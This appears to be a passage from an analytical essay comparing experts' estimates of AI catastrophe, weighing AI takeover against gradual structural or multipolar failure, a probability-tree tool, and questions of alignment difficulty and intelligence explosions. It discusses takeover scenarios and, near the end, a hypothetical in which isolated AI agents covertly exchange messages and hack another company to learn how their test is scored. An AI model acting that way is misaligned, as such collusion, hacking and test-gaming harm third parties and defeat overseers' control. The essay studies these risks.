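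Suppose that Christiano's takeover figure and the rest of his risk could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Takeover would then range from about 15% to 33%, and the rest from 16% to 36%. Combining the extremes gives a non-takeover share of 33% to 71%. If the two parts vary independently, most results fall between roughly 40% and 65%. Both ranges include 50%, so his estimate doesn't settle whether takeover makes up more than half of the risk.

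### Testing a probability tree

The website is built around a tree of questions about how catastrophe could happen. At each branch, users divide the possible worlds into two groups and give each group a probability. At the ends of the branches, they estimate the chance of catastrophe in that kind of world. For a group A and a catastrophe E, the rule is

P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A)

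The tree has four branching points. The first separates worlds where AI makes the catastrophe more likely from worlds where it doesn't. The second divides the worlds where it does by whether the danger comes mostly from a single AI system or from many. The third divides the single-system branch by whether the system has an internal model of the danger it is causing, and the fourth divides systems with such a model by whether they expect the danger to occur. The many-system branch doesn't divide further.

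A reader might hope that the single-system branch would give the takeover share and the many-system branch the structural share. Three test cases show why this doesn't work:

| Case | Where it belongs on the tree | What shares the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-AI takeover | Danger from many systems | Structural failure |
| War after an arms race | Danger from many systems | AI systems that conspire against people |
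| One state misuses one powerful system | Danger from a single system | Takeover by a misaligned superintelligence |

The branch for many systems includes AI systems that work together against humanity, systems that fight one another, and conflicts that people start because several countries have powerful AI. A single probability for the branch therefore covers both multi-AI takeovers and structural failures, and nobody can separate the two.

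It can also be hard to count the systems. The branch for many systems applies when no single system affects the risk more than all the others combined. Suppose a company runs a million copies of one model and they take over together. This takeover falls under that branch if each copy counts as a separate system, but under the other branch if all the copies count as one. Christiano's out-of-control swarm of AI models raises this problem.

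*Various AI doom pathways and how likely they are* describes an arms-race war in which the United States and China build billions of robots that scour the Earth for the enemy. The United States wins because it reached superintelligence two hours earlier, but by then every human is dead. The essay rates this as the most likely way for AI to cause doom. The war belongs in the many-system branch at first, since both sides' machines do the killing. But if the American system became dominant in those last two hours, someone could reasonably move the war to the single-system branch, even though the same arms race caused it.

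Misuse by one state fits these categories worst, because the human intentions that make it misuse don't affect how it is classified. Suppose a dictator orders an obedient system to design a plague that will kill everyone, and the system understands what the plague will do. The case falls in the single-system branch, under "expects existential catastrophe," together with a superintelligence that kills people for its own purposes. If the system wrongly predicts that the plague will spare most people, the case falls in the other group, with well-meaning systems that make mistakes.

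The tree divides worlds by where most of the danger comes from, not by what causes the catastrophe. Suppose someone is certain that most of the danger comes from one system, and estimates an 18% risk from that system and a separate 12% risk from war between countries. She would enter the whole 30% under the single-system branch and zero under the branch for many systems, even though the structural share of her risk could be as high as 12 ÷ 30, or 40%.

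Critch's estimate fits the tree fairly well, with early loss of control on the single-system branch and industrial dehumanization on the many-system branch. Christiano's doesn't fit, because he seems to have many systems in mind even when he describes takeover. Most of his 22 points for takeover could move to the many-system branch, alongside war and other mistakes, which would make him look more worried about multipolar failure than Critch.

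Asking users two more questions would fix much of this problem: do AI systems that don't share human values end up in control, and if not, did a person intend the harm? The answers would separate takeover, misuse and structural failure however many AI systems are involved, though people would still disagree about how to classify a case where a dictator didn't foresee the consequences.

The tree is meant to help people find where they disagree, which it can do even when two of its paths share a branch. Herrington doesn't claim that it measures structural risk. Thinking about what an AI system expects also led the group to a danger they had mostly overlooked, that a powerful, otherwise aligned system could make a terrible mistake. They came to consider this significantly more likely than before. It is neither takeover nor misuse, so an author with only those two categories would have to leave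 it in the residual.

The website also includes ready-made worldviews for prominent figures. An AI generated these from public statements, and the figures haven't endorsed them, so they don't belong in the comparison table.

Several readers disliked the choice of questions. One thought a system's beliefs about catastrophe were irrelevant to forecasting catastrophe, and cared more about whether governments would agree to a strong ban and how hard alignment is. Another wanted to know whether AI progress would be fast or slow. In reply to a similar complaint, Herrington said that some parts of any shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others. That is true, but leaving out politics makes it harder to record why someone expects structural failure.

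An earlier version of the tree had the same weakness. According to *Are we locked into p(doom)*, a project member's account, it had about a dozen entries on what AI models can do and only two on the world around them, "conducive human policy" and "sustained capacity for development." The member thought people could reasonably regard both as certain. Someone who shared Critch's worries about competition would have had almost nothing to estimate.

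*My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* discusses a different structure, a list of eleven claims that the podcast host Liron Shapira calls the "Doom Train." Anyone who rejects AI doom is supposed to accept at least one, such as that AI won't try to conquer the universe or that developers have a safe process for building it. Someone could accept both of those and still expect Critch's industrial dehumanization scenario, which requires neither a hostile AI nor a disobedient one. If people treat each claim as a way to escape doom, they will count some structural failures as safe.

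## Which beliefs about the world drive the difference

Critch and Christiano would still disagree if they counted catastrophes in the same way. Critch's figures imply about a 77% chance of catastrophe for a world that avoids an early takeover, and Christiano's imply at most 31%. Most of this gap seems to come from different views of how well society notices and fixes its mistakes. The split between takeover and multipolar failure also depends on whether AI improves itself so fast that slow failures have no time to happen, and on how hard it is to build AI systems that do what people want.

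### Does society correct its mistakes?

The researcher who replied to Christiano in 2023 thought the world was so robust that derailing it would take active effort. Everyday failures mostly support this view. When a bank's software misprices loans, the bank loses money and fixes the software. When a factory poisons a river, the neighbours get sick, complain and sue. A takeover is different because the people who would fix the problem lose the power to do so. Someone can therefore worry little about most failures and still worry a lot about takeover.

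Critch expects competition to gradually remove these corrections. He explained how in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where Christiano asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would act against their interests. In Critch's account, the board of an automated company at first meets regularly with the AI that runs it, to check that the AI is still doing what the board wants. Then the board notices that these meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

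Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. A number very close to 1 isn't 1, and the difference matters when a company makes many decisions. Suppose an automated company has a 99.99% chance of making any one decision as its board would wish. The chance that it gets every decision right is

- over 10,000 decisions: 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 37%
- over 1,000,000 decisions: 0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero

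The arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent and leaves out how much harm they do. A company that catches its bad decisions within a week can survive thousands of them. The arithmetic therefore shows why companies need to correct their errors, but not that they will fail to do so.

Christiano answered that the AI in this story is simply misaligned. To him, a system that keeps its board happy while drifting further from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He asked why an aligned AI wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. He also doubted that companies serving people would be outcompeted, because looking after people takes such a small share of what an automated economy could produce. Critch agreed that the share is tiny in the long run, but he thinks that early on, companies that aim only to acquire more resources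 could quickly outgrow the rest.

Another reader gave Critch some support by pointing out that companies already aim to raise their share price, which isn't the same as benefiting their shareholders. For example, a power company may pay a shareholder a slightly larger dividend because it pollutes the air she breathes.

Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on how much effort it takes to check the AI. If one team can check it in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned when the board cancels the first meeting, and better rules could bring the meetings back. If checking takes a large part of the human effort that went into training the AI, the case looks much more like Christiano's problem. This seems right, and experiments could help answer the question, although neither man offered any measurements.

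The disagreement looks smaller when expressed as a yearly risk. Spread evenly over his ten years, Christiano's 31% is a little under 4% a year. Critch gives a 65% chance that people escape an early loss of control, and he assigns 40 of those 65 points to industrial dehumanization in the decade from 2030, which comes to about 9% a year. Neither of them thinks in yearly rates, but at either rate society would get through most years without a fatal mistake. Even at Christiano's rate, the cumulative risk would reach 77% after forty years if the rate never fell. Optimism about the long run therefore requires believing that the danger shrinks, as well as that society usually copes.

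### Would powerful people let it happen?

In 2021 Carl Shulman gave a more detailed version of the objection that powerful people would prevent extinction if they recognised the danger and agreed on a remedy. He pointed out that a few countries, mainly the United States, its allies and China, control much of the world economy and even more of the AI industry. They regulate companies and invade small countries for far less serious reasons than extinction, and so far they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

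Shulman then supposed that alignment works well enough that a government's own AI would not lie blatantly about a coming extermination. Superintelligent advisers would tell leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was going to die. Those leaders could force a slowdown at home, and they are few enough to reach an international bargain. They could also accept a large setback and still stay ahead of smaller countries. He compared their motivation to the fear of nuclear war, which is much stronger than the motivation to limit climate change. The argument would fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

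Critch gave at least a 10% chance that, at some point this century, two or more cultures would compete to give up control of their technology until everyone died. He gave at most about 3% to a takeover by a single power. Both estimates had fallen significantly over the previous three years or so, because computer scientists had begun to discuss bad outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. Critch asked Shulman for a percentage, but Shulman didn't give one. Shulman thought the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though they probably wouldn't.

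By 2024 Critch's estimates were 50% for the slow route and 35% for an early loss of control. The categories aren't identical to those in his earlier estimates, but both routes had become much more likely in his view, and the early one had grown by a larger factor. His 2021 explanation shows that he lowered his estimate when he saw society responding. He agrees with the optimists that correction can work, but doubts that it will work well enough.

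History offers some evidence that holding power isn't enough to keep it. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud pointed out that kings once owned everything and had absolute power, yet ended up as figureheads with a very small share of the new wealth. Presumably few of them wanted this. But they lost power to other people, and many of their descendants live comfortably, so the example supports a gradual loss of influence much better than extinction.

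Recognising the danger might not help if frightened leaders respond by telling their own companies to hurry rather than by signing a treaty. Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario AI 2027, told 80,000 Hours that governments will eventually see an intelligence explosion in another country as a threat to their existence, much as they would a rival neighbour's nuclear programme. One participant in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thought the idea of a life-or-death struggle with China would be far easier to invoke than to control.

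Agreeing on a remedy may be harder still. Nearly all the people who commented on Critch's 2024 post were worried about AI, but they proposed very different remedies. One wanted the government to nationalise AI development and continue it cautiously in a secure laboratory. Another wanted to start preparing for a pause at once, guessing that companies and countries would need about three years. A third preferred to enhance some humans so they could keep up with AI, and a fourth suggested reserving certain jobs by law for people with credentials that machines can't obtain. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* favours an international ban on building more powerful AI.

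Shulman's argument counts heavily against Critch's 50%, because extinction is the outcome that powerful people have most reason to prevent, and a slow process would give them years to act. The argument is weaker against a loss of influence that people survive, because rich people might not notice the loss and some of them might not mind it. Someone persuaded by Shulman should therefore give structural failure a smaller share of extinction risk than of existential risk as a whole.

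### Will anyone prevent an intelligence explosion?

An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid acceleration in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research even faster. A commenter on Critch's 2024 post thought an intelligence explosion would be possible but relatively easy to prevent if people were scared enough, and that people probably would be. The commenter believed Critch thought something similar, and asked Kokotajlo for his opinion.

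The reply, almost certainly Kokotajlo's, was that people won't be scared enough. Its writer added that the leaders of all the major AI companies were excited about an intelligence explosion and were building AI into their research as fast as they could. Someone else doubted this, because the companies seemed to be getting much less research out of their models than they could. Another participant answered that a company might sensibly wait until its models were good enough and then switch its effort to automating research. On 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that the companies plan to automate AI research first so that they can go faster.

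Even if people came to fear AI, that might not be enough to keep dangerous systems from being built. One participant argued that if every country stopped large training runs immediately, better algorithms and cheaper hardware would still put dangerous AI within reach of small private data centres in about ten years. Home servers would follow, and then ordinary computers. To prevent this, governments would have to monitor ever smaller machines, confiscate some of them and inspect one another's secret military sites. The participant didn't think any government would accept those measures.

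According to the next reply, a ten-year pause would be difficult, but even one year would substantially improve humanity's chances of staying in control. Both claims could be true, and the difference between one year and ten matters a great deal for the split between takeover and multipolar failure. A year might be enough to fix a dangerous system, but Critch's slow route needs a decade or more in which AI can run the economy but hasn't already determined the future in some other way.

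Kokotajlo's scenario moves too fast to include that decade. He told Lawfare that the companies in AI 2027 automate AI research in 2027, which causes an intelligence explosion, and everything else "gets steamrolled by it." Farms and hospitals might then still employ millions of people when humans or AIs gain lasting control. Gradual replacement would have failed to happen for lack of time, not because governments protected those jobs.

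An intelligence explosion could also lead to catastrophe without an AI takeover. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that it would force the world to handle many challenges much faster than human institutions can manage, without time for long deliberation or trial and error. Aligned superintelligence could help with some of them, but others would arrive before it did. Agreements to share power may be feasible only if people make them before the explosion starts. A country that expected to be helpless within a year might attack its rival while it still could. An explosion therefore makes fast structural failures, such as a war nobody wanted, more likely, but preventing one gives slow failures more time to develop.

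A commenter on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objected that most of the challenges it raises besides AI takeover would never arise, because they depend on humans controlling superintelligence. In reply, "finm" agreed that anyone who considers takeover overwhelmingly likely should focus strongly on preventing it. The two seem to agree on this reasoning but disagree about how likely humans are to keep control.

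Both sides of the exchange under Critch's post can point to public statements by company leaders. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. So company leaders can be worried enough to warn the public. But signing the statement did not mean giving up the goal that Kokotajlo was worried about, since in October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

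A company may also withhold a model voluntarily. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months because it was worried about misuse. But it kept developing larger models, so the delay doesn't show that a developer would stop its research for years.

A government might refuse to slow the industry down even if company leaders asked it to. Such a refusal would be only weak evidence against Shulman's picture of governments forcing a slowdown, because he was imagining government leaders whose own trusted AI had told them that they were about to die. A president who refuses without such a warning might agree after receiving one.

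All of this bears more on the total risk than on how it divides. A long pause on more powerful AI would delay both takeover and economic replacement. A short pause that researchers used to improve alignment would mostly reduce takeover risk, while companies could keep automating with existing models. The structural share of the risk would then rise even though the total had fallen.

### How hard is alignment?

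Combined with the question of an intelligence explosion, the difficulty of alignment largely determines which kind of failure is most likely:

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| An explosion happens | War, human takeover or rushed decisions that nobody can reverse | AI takeover, perhaps within months |
| People prevent an explosion | Gradual disempowerment | Multi-AI takeover, after people have come to depend on many systems |

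These are only tendencies. One commenter expected that if progress were slow and AI systems obeyed their owners, there would be many powerful systems, because other companies would soon catch up with the first. The first system's actions would then matter much less than they do in stories about a single superintelligence. Critch's worries belong mainly in the lower left of the table, and Yudkowsky's in the upper right.

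Easier alignment lowers the risk of takeover and leaves more probability for whatever comes afterwards. If Critch halved his 35% estimate for takeover to 17.5% but kept the 77% chance that humanity dies out after avoiding it, the probability of industrial dehumanization would rise from 50% to about 63%. But easier alignment might also reduce that second risk. One of his readers argued that people could ask obedient AI systems to work out how all the systems should cooperate. Each system would also have a reason to make itself more cooperative if there was even a small chance that the others would do the same. For structural failure to remain 59% of Critch's total risk when takeover risk halves, the 77% would have to fall to about 30%. That is a large drop to expect from better advice, so easier alignment probably raises structural failure's share of the risk even when it makes structural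 failure less likely.

Researchers disagree about how far technical success would help. Kulveit and colleagues argue that addressing gradual disempowerment requires both technical research and governance. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant said that the current technical plans are necessary but not sufficient, since nobody knows what to do even if they fully succeed. Another thought this wasn't quite accurate, because *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, bears directly on gradual disempowerment. Corrigible systems would help people who wanted to take back control, but they would help much less if the person giving the orders was the one who had removed oversight, for example by cancelling board meetings.

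Alignment could also succeed only in part. A reader of Christiano's 2023 estimate imagined an AI that won't kill people but will let them die out, and asked how precise and stable alignment has to be for things to go well. A society run by such systems might look like an ordinary case of gradual disempowerment. The blame could fall on the systems or on the competition that put them in charge, depending on how much better people could have made the systems. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate even when everyone uses the same definitions.

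Good test results may be weak evidence of how hard alignment is. A participant in another discussion argued that developers will probably get better at removing the misalignment they can detect, while the kinds they can't test for get worse. Someone who accepts this should be slow to lower their estimate of takeover risk when new models seem better behaved.

Even a dramatic failure might not resolve the disagreement. Suppose a developer isolates several hundred AI agents from one another to test their hacking ability. The agents find a way to exchange messages, then break into another company's computers to learn how the test is scored.

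This would support the view that alignment is hard, because the agents would have gone to great lengths to do something their developer didn't want. It would also show that many AI systems can cooperate without permission, making a multi-AI takeover easier to imagine. But understanding a score is a very different goal from governing the world, and a system could pursue the first for years without ever attempting the second.

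The imagined attack would also bear on whether society corrects its mistakes. Suppose the victim noticed it within days, but the developer took another week to discover its own agents were responsible. An optimist could point out that people caught the problem and responded, while a pessimist could reply that more capable agents might do something irreversible in less than a week. A slow economic decline would leave far more time to react. The attack would therefore be a reason to raise one's estimate of takeover risk somewhat, but only weak evidence about whether companies and governments would let people lose their place in an economy run by obedient AI systems.
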